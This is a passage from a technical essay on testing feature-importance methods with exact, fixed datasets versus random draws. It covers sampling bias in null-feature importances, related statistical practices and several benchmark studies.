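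The probability dataset with p = 0.3 has eight combinations of the hidden switch S and the two fair variables Z₁ and Z₂. The four with S = 1 have a probability of 0.3/4 = 0.075 each, and the four with S = 2 have 0.7/4 = 0.175 each. A table of 1,000 rows therefore contains 75 copies of each combination with S = 1 and 175 of each with S = 2. The smallest n that works is the lowest common denominator of the probabilities. Here the probabilities are 3/40 and 7/40, so 40 rows would be enough.

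For the three-bit number Y = X₁ + 2X₂ + 4X₃, each of the eight combinations has a probability of 1/8 and gets 125 of the 1,000 rows. Pries and colleagues print these counts next to those of a random draw:

| Y | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | Fixed draw | Random draw | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 125 | 133 | +8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 125 | 136 | +11 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 125 | 121 | −4 |
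| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 125 | 115 | −10 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 125 | 129 | +4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 125 | 124 | −1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 125 | 109 | −16 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 125 | 133 | +8 |

Counts in a random draw of this size have a standard deviation of about 10, so there is nothing unusual about these differences. Even so, they give the first two features a correlation that is absent from the distribution. X₁ is 1 in 508 rows, X₂ is 1 in 478, and both are 1 in 248, so their correlation is

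$$\frac{0.248-0.508\times0.478}{\sqrt{0.508\times0.492\times0.478\times0.522}}\approx\frac{0.0052}{0.2497}\approx0.02$$

In the fixed draw, both are 1 in exactly 250 rows, and the correlation is 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.

### How much a random draw shifts the importances

The noise hardly matters for the three-bit number. Applying the Berkelmans-Pries dependency and the Shapley formula to the random counts gives importances of 0.334, 0.333 and 0.334, all within 0.001 of the correct 1/3. Here, the dependency of Y on a set of bits varies with the sum of the squared proportions, which barely changes when the proportions are slightly unequal. For X₂, which is 1 in 47.8% of the rows, the sum is 0.501 instead of 0.5.

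The same rows give a worse result if the outcome is the XOR of X₁ and X₂. Because X₂ is 0 in 52.2% of the rows, guessing that Y equals X₁ is right 52.2% of the time, and X₁ alone has a dependency of 0.044 instead of 0. X₂ alone has a dependency of 0.017, because X₁ is closer to balanced. The importances are 0.514 for X₁ and 0.486 for X₂.

Pries and colleagues accept a score within 0.01 of the derived value. On this random draw, a program that computed their measure exactly would therefore fail the XOR test. With 1,000 random rows, the shares of ones in X₁ and X₂ each have a standard deviation of 0.016, and by the normal approximation, the XOR importances differ from 1/2 by more than 0.01 in about 43% of draws.

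### Null features in a random draw

Noise causes a different problem for null features, because it always shifts their importances in the same direction. One of the published datasets has three null binary features and an outcome set by an independent coin flip, so all three importances should be 0.

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 random rows from this distribution, about 125 for each of the eight combinations of feature values. The share of heads among 125 coin flips has a standard deviation of about 0.045, so it is rarely exactly one half. In the sampled table, knowing the features therefore shifts the probabilities of Y a little, and the dependency measure counts a shift in either direction as positive.

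The average size of this effect follows from three facts. With k combinations of feature values and n rows, the share of heads within one combination differs from the share in the whole table with a standard deviation of ½√((k − 1)/n). The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 is √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations. The shift counts heads and tails alike, which doubles it, and the largest possible shift for a fair coin is 1. The estimated dependency of Y on all the features together is therefore on average

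$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{n}}=0.798\times\sqrt{\frac{7}{1000}}\approx0.067$$

The three features share this total equally, so each gets 0.022 on average, more than twice the tolerance.

In an exact dataset, sixteen rows are enough to give every feature an importance of 0. Each of the eight combinations of feature values appears once with heads and once with tails, so the probability of heads is still one half when all three features are known. The same is true for any smaller subset of the features, so every term in the Shapley formula is 0.

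The sixteen combinations also explain why Pries and colleagues used 2,000 rows for their null datasets and 1,000 for all the others. With 1,000 rows, each combination would need 62.5 copies, whereas 2,000 rows allow 125. They write that the larger number ensures that the features are null, but 1,000 rows could have done that too. If each of the eight feature combinations had 63 heads and 62 tails, the coin would be slightly unfair, with heads in 50.4% of the rows, but the features would still be independent of it. If instead half of the combinations had 63 heads and the other half 62, the joint dependency would be 0.008 instead of 0.

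The next table shows the average importance of each of the three null features. In the last column, the value function is mutual information divided by the one bit of uncertainty in the coin flip.

| Rows | Berkelmans-Pries | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random | 0.022 | 0.0017 |
| 2,000 random | 0.016 | 0.0008 |
| 5,000 random | 0.010 | 0.0003 |
| 100,000 random | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
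| 16 exact | 0 | 0 |

It takes about 5,000 random rows to bring the average down to the tolerance, and many individual draws would still exceed it. The two measures differ because the error in mutual information is inversely proportional to the number of rows, while the error in the Berkelmans-Pries dependency is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. Ten times as many rows therefore reduce the first error tenfold but the second only about threefold. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) gives the usual correction for mutual information, which is to subtract d/(2N) from the estimate, where N is the number of rows and d is the number of degrees of freedom, here 7. Pries and colleagues had more reason than most to avoid random draws, since their measure is unusually sensitive to them.

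### Why averaging over draws leaves a bias

The usual remedy for sampling noise, repeating the experiment with fresh random data and averaging the results, reduces the variance but does not remove the bias. In the example with 1,000 rows, the estimated joint dependency varies by about 0.02 between draws, and the average over 100 draws would vary by only about 0.002. That average would still be near 0.067 rather than 0.

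Sampling errors cancel only if they can be both positive and negative. The share of heads in fair coin flips is too high in some draws and too low in others, so it averages out at one half. A dependency cannot be negative, so when its true value is 0, every error is upward. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* likewise attributes the bias of information measures to noise in the estimated probabilities, combined with the fact that the measures cannot go below 0. It recommends significance testing as the most straightforward way to allow for the bias when comparing two values.

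*Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* shows the effect in simulated recordings of two neurons responding to different stimuli. The simulation sorts each neuron's spike counts into bins and estimates how much information the two neurons together carry about the stimulus. The estimate is still above the value computed from the true probabilities, even when averaged over 100 repetitions. The gap shrinks with more trials and grows with more bins. The formula for null features above behaves the same way, with k in place of the number of bins.

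Trained models can show a related bias. *Mean decrease in impurity*, a common score for decision trees, adds up how much the splits on a feature separate the outcomes. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) reports earlier findings that this score can be above zero for pure noise features, especially in deep trees with small leaves, and that global SHAP scores can have a similar bias. Features with many different values are affected most because they offer more places to split, and so more chances to fit noise. One published correction shrinks the SHAP values from the training data according to how well they agree with those from held-out data. The 2026 paper instead penalizes features whose importance is unstable, which reduces the scores of uninformative features with many values.

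The upward bias affects scores near their minimum, and estimates of larger importances may not have it. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) estimated a Shapley importance with a known value of 4.585 for a feature that had a correlation of 0.9 with another. Over 50 random datasets, the average error was −0.048 with 500 rows and +0.004 with 2,000. Neither average is clearly different from 0, because the estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.5 across datasets, which leaves an uncertainty of about 0.07 in an average of 50. The larger problem was this spread, which fell only from 0.51 with 500 rows to 0.46 with 2,000, while the method's own standard error fell from 0.29 to 0.15 and so understated it.

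### Five null features with ten values each

Pries and colleagues describe an extreme case of the bias. Five features and the outcome are all independent, and each is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 9, so the importances in the distribution are all 0. But the features have 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations of values, and in a table with far fewer rows, almost every row has a unique combination. Among 1,000 random rows, only about five pairs of rows share one.

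Someone who knows all five feature values can therefore look up the row and read off the outcome. The dependency of Y on the five features is almost 1 in this table, and by symmetry each feature gets an importance of about 1/5. Pries and colleagues call 1/5 the desired outcome because their measure describes the dataset it is given. For the distribution behind the table, the correct importance is 0. A tester using a random draw would have to decide which answer to count as correct, whereas in an exact dataset the two answers are the same.

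An exact version of this example needs a row for every combination of the five features and the outcome, or 10⁶ rows in total. If the same number of rows were drawn at random, each combination of feature values would have only about ten rows, too few to show that all ten outcomes are equally likely. The estimated joint dependency would average about 0.42, and each null feature would get an importance of about 0.08, eight times the tolerance.

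### How the table grows

The number of combinations is the product of the number of values each variable can take, so it grows exponentially with the number of features. Twenty binary features with an independent binary outcome have about 2.1 million combinations, and thirty have about 2.1 billion. If the features determine the outcome, as they do in XOR, the outcome adds no combinations.

Rare values also make the table longer. Three independent binary features have only eight combinations, but if each feature is 1 with a probability of 1%, all three are 1 in one row out of a million, so the exact dataset needs a million rows. A tester can instead store each combination once, weighted by its probability, if the importance method accepts weighted rows. Weights do not help with the five ten-valued features, where the million rows are all different.

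Leaving out some of the combinations is riskier. The four rows below contain half of the eight combinations of three binary variables:

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the shortened four-row table, C is the XOR of A and B, but checking only the correlations would not reveal this. Each variable is 1 in half of the rows, and each pair of variables takes all four combinations of values once, so every pair is independent. If A and B were meant to be null features and C the coin flip, the shortened table would give each feature an importance of 1/2, while the full eight-row table would give the correct value of 0.

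### Continuous features

A continuous variable can take infinitely many values, so no finite table can contain them all. A tester can still choose values that match some properties of the distribution exactly.

The simplest properties to match are the means, variances and covariances. A program draws a random sample, subtracts the mean of each column, combines the columns so that they are uncorrelated with variance 1, and then recombines them to produce the required covariances. The mvrnorm function in the statistical language R has an option for this. According to R Documentation's *Simulate from a Multivariate Normal Distribution*, the requested means and covariances then apply to the sample and not only to the population.

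This is enough for a linear model with explained variance as the value function, because the fit of a linear regression depends only on means, variances and covariances. For Y = 2X₁ + X₂ with a correlation of 0.5, a matched sample of twenty rows gives the Shapley values 4.625 and 2.375 exactly. If the outcome includes noise, the tester has to generate the noise as another matched column and make its sample covariance with each feature exactly zero.

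Other outcomes depend on properties that this procedure leaves to chance. For Y = ZW, with Z and W independent, the covariance between Z and Y is the average of Z²W. This is 0 in the distribution but usually not in the sample, so Z alone will seem slightly informative. Without binning, the Berkelmans-Pries dependency fails completely on such a table, because no value occurs twice in a continuous column and so each feature alone identifies the row and its outcome. Two null features would each get an importance of 1/2.

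Another approach is to replace the continuous variable with a grid of well-chosen points. Zhang and Sun (2022), in *The hidden factor*, use one in planning genetic studies. For n values of a standard normal variable, they take the points

$$\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{j-0.375}{n+0.25}\right),\qquad j=1,\dots,n$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the value that a normal variable stays below with that probability. With n = 5 the points are about −1.18, −0.50, 0, 0.50 and 1.18. Their mean is exactly 0, but their variance is 0.66 instead of 1, because five points cannot represent the tails of the distribution.

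Combining such a grid for Z with one for W gives 25 rows. For any value of Z, Y = ZW averages exactly 0 over these rows, so neither feature alone explains any of the variance, and the two importances are equal. Dividing all the points by 0.81 raises their variance to 1, and the importances then have the correct value of 1/2 each. But the same rescaled grid would be misleading for Y = Z², which has a variance of 2 when Z is normal and only about 0.86 on the grid.

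Adding points reduces this error but doesn't remove it. A tester who wants exact values can instead treat the grid as a discrete distribution and derive the importances for that distribution. The results are then exact, but they are no longer about normal variables.

### The same idea in other fields

Engineers and agricultural researchers have long laid out experiments this way. A full factorial design has one run for every combination of the settings under study. JMP's *Overview of Full Factorial Design* (2026) gives the example of three factors with two, three and four levels, which need 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 runs. JMP explains that the estimated effects in such a design are uncorrelated, so removing one effect from the analysis leaves the others unchanged. Because the number of runs grows quickly, experimenters often omit some of the combinations and use a fractional factorial design, such as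 the four-row table above.

A full factorial design differs from an exact dataset in two ways. It gives all combinations equal weight, whereas an exact dataset can have any proportions. For example, two binary features with a correlation of 0.6 fit in ten rows: four with both at 0, four with both at 1, and one for each mixed combination. More importantly, an experimenter using a factorial design chooses the settings but has to measure the outcome, which varies by chance, while an exact dataset fixes the outcome too. Balancing only the features would not have solved the problem with the null dataset. If each of the eight combinations had exactly 125 rows but the tester still flipped a coin for every outcome, the joint dependency would average 0.067, as before.

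Stratified sampling has the same limitation. It divides a population into groups and fixes the number of people to draw from each, which removes the noise in the group sizes but not the noise within the groups. It becomes a fixed draw only if the groups are defined by all the variables, including the outcome. Quasi-random sampling replaces random points with a sequence that covers the space evenly. The first four points of the two-dimensional Sobol sequence, a widely used example, fall into the four different quarters of the unit square. Rounding their coordinates to 0 or 1 gives each of the four feature combinations of the XOR dataset once. Quasi-random sampling is more useful for continuous variables. It does not remove the error there, but for smooth functions the error falls almost as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of points, instead of 1/√n as with random sampling.

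Statisticians use a construction almost identical to the fixed draw when they plan studies. To find a study's power, the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size, they can simulate thousands of studies or analyse one artificial table that matches their expectations, called an exemplary or representative dataset. In SAS's *The GLMPOWER Procedure*, the user lists each distinct row of the design with a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A row with weight w then appears Nw times in a study of N participants. The noncentrality parameter, which determines the power, is N times a number computed from the weighted rows, so the same short table works for every sample size. *Power and sample size for cluster randomized and stepped wedge trials* (2020) applies the method to trials that randomize whole groups of people, such as clinics or villages.

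Zhang and Sun trace the idea to a 1986 paper by O'Brien and a 2007 extension by Lyles and colleagues. They handle uncertain outcomes by splitting each row in two. If a person with certain genes and a certain age has a 30% risk of a disease, the table lists that person once as ill, with a weight of 0.3, and once as healthy, with a weight of 0.7. This avoids the divisibility problem for the outcome. For combinations of discrete features, they multiply the probabilities by the number of rows and round the results to whole numbers. They also offer a partly random alternative that simulates the features and computes the rest by formula. They found that its key estimate varied little with more than 10,000 simulated rows. Its computing time does not depend on the size of the planned study, whereas the representative dataset becomes cumbersome for very large studies, which are common in genetics.

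Particle physicists call their version the Asimov data set. *Asymptotic formulae for likelihood-based tests of new physics* (Cowan, Cranmer and colleagues, 2010) took the name from Isaac Asimov's short story *Franchise*, in which a single representative voter replaces the whole electorate. A physicist planning a search for a new particle sets the number of events in each bin of a histogram to its expected value. Fitting the model to these numbers returns the true parameters, just as a correct importance method returns the derived importances on an exact dataset. The expected values need not be whole numbers, because the terms that would require whole numbers cancel out when hypotheses are compared.

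If the known processes are expected to produce 100 events and the new particle would add 10, the Asimov data set has 110 events. The test statistic for the hypothesis that there is no new particle is 2(110 ln 1.1 − 10) ≈ 0.97, and its square root, 0.98, is the significance in standard deviations that a typical experiment would reach. Physicists usually require 5 for a discovery, so this search would need more data. *A Practical Guide to Sensitivity Projections for Beyond the Standard Model Physics* (2026) still uses the method and shows that when two hypotheses differ little in every bin, the statistic is close to Pearson's chi-squared, which is 10²/100 = 1 in this example.

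The result from an Asimov data set approximates the median over many random experiments. Cowan and colleagues justify this by showing that, in large samples, the test statistic moves in only one direction as the estimated signal strength increases, so the median estimate gives the median statistic. In contrast, a chance association in either direction raises the importance of a null feature, so the 0 from an exact dataset is the lowest value that a random draw could give, not a typical one. Cowan and colleagues also derive formulas for how much the significance would vary between real experiments. Pries and colleagues give no such formulas for their fixed draws, which therefore do not show how a method's scores vary on random data.

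## What random sampling tests that a fixed draw cannot

A fixed draw of an exact dataset removes only the variation in the rows, so importance scores can still vary for other reasons. Many methods first train a model, and training may involve chance. A method may also add randomness by shuffling columns, for example, or by sampling a few of the feature orders in the Shapley formula instead of using them all. The overall result of a benchmark also depends on which datasets the tester chose.

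### Variation that remains on an exact dataset

Pries and colleagues ran a random forest score twice on one exact dataset, the three-bit number with a clone of X₁ and with Y² as a fifth feature. The table gives the scores, their shares of the total, and the derived importances.

| | Clone of X₁ | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | Y² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 12.1 | 11.7 | 17.9 | 15.2 | 37.7 |
| Second run | 11.4 | 12.0 | 17.4 | 15.6 | 37.1 |
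| First run, share | 0.128 | 0.124 | 0.189 | 0.161 | 0.399 |
| Second run, share | 0.122 | 0.128 | 0.186 | 0.167 | 0.397 |
| Derived | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.338 |

The two identical columns swapped ranks between the runs, which can only be chance. The shares changed by at most 0.006, but the share of Y² was about 0.06 too high both times, so most of the difference from the derived values is systematic. X₂ also ranked above X₃ in both runs, probably because Y² is a better substitute for X₃ than for X₂. A tree can reproduce X₃ with one cut on Y², between 9 and 16, but needs three cuts to reproduce X₂.

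Pries and colleagues ran each method only once per dataset in their main experiment, and they acknowledge that repeating and averaging would give a better view of the random methods. They consider randomness undesirable in principle, because they believe a dataset should have a unique set of importances. A fixed draw makes this randomness easy to measure because the rows never change, so all the spread between runs comes from training and the importance calculation. A tester can separate these two sources by repeating the calculation on one trained model and then retraining the model.

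Row noise can also return inside a method. Each tree in a random forest normally trains on rows drawn at random from the table, with replacement. If the table has 1,000 rows and eight equally common combinations, the number of copies of each combination in a tree's sample has a standard deviation of about 10, as in an ordinary random draw. Randomly splitting the table into 800 training rows and 200 test rows has a similar effect. The test set contains 25 copies of each combination on average, with a standard deviation of about 4. Splitting the copies of every combination in the same ratio avoids this variation.

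### Three arguments for random draws

People who use importance methods on finite samples need to know how far off a score is likely to be at their sample size, in which direction, and whether they can trust a reported confidence interval. Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, derive such intervals. They train models on a sample of the feature subsets rather than on all of them, and the number of subsets they sample is proportional to the number of rows. Their estimate has one error from learning the prediction models from limited data and another from omitting subsets. In large samples the variances of the two errors add, and the intervals are calculated from the sum.

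A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, so a single fixed table cannot test its coverage. If a method returns the correct score on an exact dataset, any interval around that score contains the true value, however narrow it is. Checking coverage takes many random datasets. An estimate of 95% coverage has a standard error of 3 percentage points with 50 datasets and 0.7 points with 1,000.

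An exact dataset can even make the worse of two estimators look better. The d/(2N) correction for mutual information removes a sampling bias that an exact table does not have. On 1,000 random rows of the dataset with three null features and a coin flip, the uncorrected estimate for all three features together averages 0.005 bits, and the corrected one averages about 0. On the exact table with sixteen rows, the uncorrected estimate is 0 and the corrected one is −0.32 bits.

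The reply is that an exact dataset represents the limit of unlimited data. If a method depends only on the proportions in the table and gives the wrong scores there, collecting more rows will not help. A tester can check whether a method depends on the number of rows by copying every row ten times. A method that uses only proportions will return the same scores, while the corrected estimate above will change to −0.03 bits. These checks do not measure bias, variance or coverage at a given sample size, which require random draws.

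Repeated rows are another problem. The exact XOR table with 1,000 rows contains only four different rows, each 250 times, so any ordinary split puts all four into both the training and the test set. A program that only stored the training rows would predict the test set perfectly, so the test cannot distinguish a model that has learned the rule from one that has memorized the table. A score based on test error has the same weakness.

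The four rows here are the whole population, so a model trained on all of them has nothing left to generalize to. Withholding one row does not create a fair test. If the row with X₁ = X₂ = 1 is missing from training, XOR and OR fit the other three equally well. With more features, it is better to train on random rows and evaluate on the exact table. Ten independent fair bits have 1,024 combinations, and a random training set of 200 rows contains about 180 of them on average. More than 80% of the combinations in the evaluation table are then new to the model.

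Exact ties may also trigger behaviour that noisy data never would. In the exact XOR table, no single split on either feature improves the prediction. Pries and colleagues report that the importances from AdaBoost added up to 0 instead of 1 on three XOR datasets. AdaBoost normally combines trees with only one split each, so probably none of its splits improved the prediction. In a random draw, one feature would be slightly informative by chance, and a program that rescales its scores would scale even this small importance up to a total of 1.

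The tie was useful here because one-split trees cannot represent XOR, and rescaled noise would have hidden the failure. But a tie can also stop a method that would have worked on real data, such as a program that builds deeper trees but makes no split without an immediate gain. A tester can distinguish these cases with a second exact table that is slightly unbalanced. For example, the two combinations with X₂ = 0 could have 260 rows each and the two with X₂ = 1 could have 240 each. X₁ alone then has a Berkelmans-Pries dependency of 0.04 and X₂ alone has 0, so the derived importances are 0.52 and 0.48. This table breaks the tie without adding sampling noise. For perfect dependence, the tester can similarly replace a clone with a copy that differs in a few rows and derive the importances again.

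### The 2026 simulation study

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen used repeated random draws to test how well different prediction programs recover importances. They focused mainly on tabular foundation models, which are pretrained neural networks that take the labelled rows of a new table as context and predict without further fitting. They compared two of these, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three boosted-tree programs (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and with elastic net, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients.

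The 48 scenarios combine two training sizes (200 and 1,000 rows), two feature counts (10 and 50), three correlations (0, 0.5 and 0.9) and four formulas for the outcome. The formulas are a plain sum, a sum that counts only positive values, a sum of various curves, and a sum of products of two terms. All features are normally distributed, and 60% of them are null. The others are signals, proxies for signals, and redundant partners that enter the formula only through their average with a signal.

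Yasenov and Adams-Cohen derive all targets analytically. For a redundant pair with correlation ρ in the plain sum, the average of the two features has variance a = (1 + ρ)/2. The best prediction of that average from one feature is a times the feature, which has variance a². Each feature therefore has a marginal importance of a², a conditional importance of a − a² and a Shapley importance of a/2. At ρ = 0.9, these are 0.9025, 0.0475 and 0.475. With 50 features, the Shapley formula involves more than 10¹⁵ subsets, but each term of the outcome depends on at most four features and is independent of the other terms, so the Shapley values can be computed term by term and added up.

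For each scenario they drew 50 training sets, each with a fresh evaluation set of 2,000 rows. They used a suitable method for each target: LOCO for conditional importance, SAGE for Shapley importance, and a comparison of a one-feature model with a constant guess for marginal importance. SAGE takes so much computation that they ran it only on the scenarios with ten features. The table shows some of the averages. If k features are truly important, "share found" is the proportion of the k top-scoring features that are truly important. The last row gives the avoidable prediction error as a fraction of the outcome's variance.

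| | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | Boosted trees | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, curves: share found | 0.942 | 0.912 | 0.774–0.845 | 0.549 |
| Conditional, products: share found | 0.819 | 0.815 | 0.789–0.829 | 0.365 |
| Conditional, products: rank correlation | 0.734 | 0.755 | 0.651–0.710 | −0.079 |
| Shapley, curves: rank correlation | 0.803 | 0.812 | 0.788–0.816 | −0.039 |
| Products: avoidable prediction error | 0.217 | 0.265 | 0.401–0.550 | 0.808 |

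The foundation models had their clearest advantage in marginal importance, but Yasenov and Adams-Cohen point out that part of it may come from the experimental setup. They tuned the boosted trees once on all features and reused those settings for the one-feature models, which can then overfit. In the scenarios with products, every true marginal importance is 0, yet the absolute values of the boosted trees' estimates summed to between 1.7 and 6.5 times the outcome's variance. The totals were 0.07 for TabPFN-3 and 0.32 for TabICLv2. Elastic net had the lowest total, 0.007, but a linear model can hardly fit products anyway.

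For Shapley importance, the foundation models and the boosted trees were about equally good. The average rank correlation in a single scenario typically had a standard error of 0.026, so differences of 0.01 between programs mean little. Better predictions did not always bring better importances. The order reversed with products, 1,000 rows, 50 features and a correlation of 0.9, where the boosted trees found 75% of the conditionally important features on average, TabPFN-3 67% and TabICLv2 57%.

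### Model error and estimation error

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen divide the total error of an importance score into two parts. Let ψ be the target, φ the importance that the fitted models would have if one could evaluate them on the whole population, and φ̂ the estimate from the evaluation sample. Then

$$\psi-\hat\phi=\underbrace{(\psi-\phi)}_{\text{model error}}+\underbrace{(\phi-\hat\phi)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

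Model error includes the limits of the learning program and the effects of a small training set. Estimation error comes from the finite evaluation sample and from approximations in the importance method. The study reports only the total error.

On discrete data, an exact evaluation set could isolate the model error. The average over an exact table is the population average, so φ̂ equals φ as long as the importance method makes no approximations. Suppose a model trained on XOR data predicts a probability of 0.1 for (0, 0), 0.9 for the two mixed combinations and 0.5 for (1, 1), while a model with only one feature always predicts 0.5. On the exact table with four rows, the full model has a mean squared error of (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.25)/4 = 0.07, and the one-feature model has 0.25. LOCO therefore gives φ = 0.18, which differs from the target ψ = 0.25 by a model error of 0.07.

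If the tester uses 100 random evaluation rows and 30 of them are (1, 1) instead of the expected 25, the full model's error rises to 0.082 and the LOCO estimate falls to 0.168. The LOCO estimate's total error is also 0.082, of which 0.07 is model error and 0.012 is estimation error. The tester needs the exact table to separate the two.

Training the model on an exact table as well would further separate the sources of model error. Any remaining error would have to come from the learning program or its settings, because the proportions in the training data would no longer vary by chance. Both training tables should have the same number of rows, because the effect of some settings, such as the minimum number of rows in a branch of a tree, depends on the table's size.

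The 2026 study used normally distributed features, which a finite table cannot represent exactly, but its results suggest that separating the models' error from SAGE's would matter. In the plain-sum scenarios, all six programs had nearly the same error in their Shapley shares, between 0.044 and 0.047, although their avoidable prediction errors, averaged over those scenarios, ranged from 0.014 to 0.120. If the models had caused most of the error in the shares, that error would probably have differed more between programs. SAGE itself is the more likely cause, because it used only 128 of the 2,000 evaluation rows and sampled the orders of the features. A much larger evaluation sample could test this explanation.

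### Random rows from a known distribution

A tester can accept noise in the rows and still calculate reference scores from the known distribution. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach in XAI-Bench, an early software library for testing local importance methods. The library draws random rows, trains a model on them, and computes reference Shapley values for the model's individual predictions.

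Computing these values requires the model's average prediction when only some of the features are known. On real data, an analyst would need many rows with the same values of the known features, and such rows seldom exist. With normally distributed features, a formula gives the distribution of the unknown ones given the known ones. For two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, knowing that X₂ = x makes X₁ normal with mean ρx and variance 1 − ρ². The program draws values from this exact distribution, runs the model on them and averages the outputs, so the average has some sampling error.

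Liu and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times. For a neural network and features with a pairwise correlation of 0.5, scores from SHAPR, a version of SHAP for dependent features, had a 0.93 correlation with the reference values, compared with 0.81 for ordinary SHAP and 0.71 for LIME. SHAPR estimates the same conditional averages that define the reference values, whereas ordinary SHAP assumes independent features, so these correlations partly measure how well each method's target matches the benchmark's.

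The ranking of methods changed with the measure of quality. The method breakDown had the worst correlation with the reference values, −0.13, but the best result for monotonicity, which checks whether features later in the order of their scores add more to the prediction. Its monotonicity was 0.562, but random scores reached 0.525, so this measure hardly separates good methods from useless ones. In a test that retrains the model after removing the top-scoring features, on data simulated from a table of wines, SHAPR did worse than random scores (0.549 against 0.698), although its correlation with the reference values was 0.945. Without reference values, a tester could not have known which measure to trust.

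Most methods also became less faithful to the model as the correlation ρ between features rose. LIME lost up to about 90% of its faithfulness score at ρ = 0.99. An experiment like this is easy to run when the distribution has a formula, because changing ρ automatically changes the reference.

For the wine data, Liu and colleagues generated normally distributed features with the same correlations as the eleven real ones and used a model of the real data to assign the quality ratings. This makes the benchmark more realistic, but they expect a gap between synthetic and real data to remain. Their main comparison uses correlation, which ignores scale. A method that doubled every score would get the same correlation but fail a test against exact values.

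### When the target changes with the data

Varying the properties of random datasets is useful only if the tester rederives the target each time. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) created 24 datasets, each with two normally distributed features and 1,000 rows. The outcome was either the XOR of the two features or the negation of the first one. They varied the correlation between the features and flipped 0%, 25% or 50% of the labels.

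They found that importance scores shifted with these properties and that no method matched the reference values on average. LIME and a similar method gave the two features comparable scores even when only one determined the outcome. Tree Interpreter, which splits a tree's prediction into contributions from each feature, was the most sensitive to flipped labels.

Some of the reference values are wrong, though. For XOR, Ayad and colleagues multiply the importances of ½ by the share of flipped labels, so the reference rises with noise. When half of the labels are flipped at random, the outcome no longer depends on the features, so both should have an importance of 0, not ¼. In that setting, with uncorrelated features, a decision tree with 52% accuracy gave them scores of 0.83 and 0.17, which are rescaled noise.

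Even the importance of ½ for each feature with clean labels is doubtful. The features have means of 0 and 1, and if the XOR rule thresholds both at zero, the mean-1 feature is positive in 84% of rows. The mean-0 feature alone then predicts the outcome correctly 84% of the time. With explained variance as the value function and uncorrelated features, the Shapley importances are 0.73 for the mean-0 feature and 0.27 for the mean-1 feature. They become ½ each at a correlation of 1, where either feature determines the other.

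A random forest gave importances of 0.69 and 0.31 without correlation, and 0.53 and 0.47 with a correlation of 1. These importances follow the change in the recalculated correct values quite well, although correlation would seem to disturb the method if they were compared with a fixed reference of ½. Each setting had only one random dataset, so the experiment can't show how much of any remaining difference from the recalculated values is sampling noise.

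### Choosing the datasets at random

Choosing datasets is also a kind of sampling, usually small and deliberate. The 28 exact datasets of Pries and colleagues come from six constructions, and eleven of the datasets are versions of the hidden switch. A method's success rate on such datasets does not estimate how often it will succeed elsewhere.

Researchers in sensitivity analysis had the same problem with their standard test functions. One of the best known is the Ishigami function, which Virtual Library of Simulation Experiments' *Ishigami Function* describes as strongly nonlinear and nonmonotonic. It has three independent inputs, each uniform between −π and π. With the usual constants,

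$$f(x)=\sin x_1+7\sin^2x_2+0.1\,x_3^4\sin x_1$$

*Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels* (2019) lists closed formulas for its Sobol' indices, the field's standard importance scores. The first-order index of an input is its marginal importance divided by the variance of the output. The total-order index is its conditional importance divided by the same variance. The formulas give these values:

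| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.314 | 0.442 | 0 |
| Total-order | 0.558 | 0.442 | 0.244 |

Like a feature in XOR, x₃ matters only in combination with another input, in this case x₁. The Ishigami function is therefore a good test of whether a method detects interactions, but it is only one function with three inputs. In *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020) explain that results from such functions depend heavily on the choice of function, the number of inputs and the number of model runs. The best estimator on the Ishigami function may not be the best on a model with 50 inputs.

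William Becker, one of the co-authors, had proposed generating test functions at random. In the extended version that Puy and colleagues use, a program assigns each input one of ten simple functions, such as a line, a cubic, a periodic curve, a step or a function with no effect. It then adds interactions between randomly chosen pairs and triples of inputs. Puy and colleagues also randomize the number of inputs (3 to 100), the number of model runs (10 to 1,000), the distribution of the inputs (from several options), the sampling method (one of two) and the performance measure (one of two).

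They compared eight formulas for estimating total-order indices in this way. Jansen's, Janon and Monod's, and Razavi and Gupta's formulas ranked the inputs best. Azzini and Rosati's formula replaced Razavi and Gupta's in the top three for closeness to the true values. The other formulas were considerably worse. The choice of formula still depends on the purpose, but the recommendation now rests on a broad collection of functions instead of a few favourites.

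Testing on many random functions also shows how often two importance scores agree, whereas a single function shows only whether they agree on that function. *Derivative based global sensitivity analysis and its entropic link* (2023) compares an entropy-based importance score with an easily computed substitute on 1,000 random functions, and reports that the two ranked all inputs in exactly the same order for about three quarters of them.

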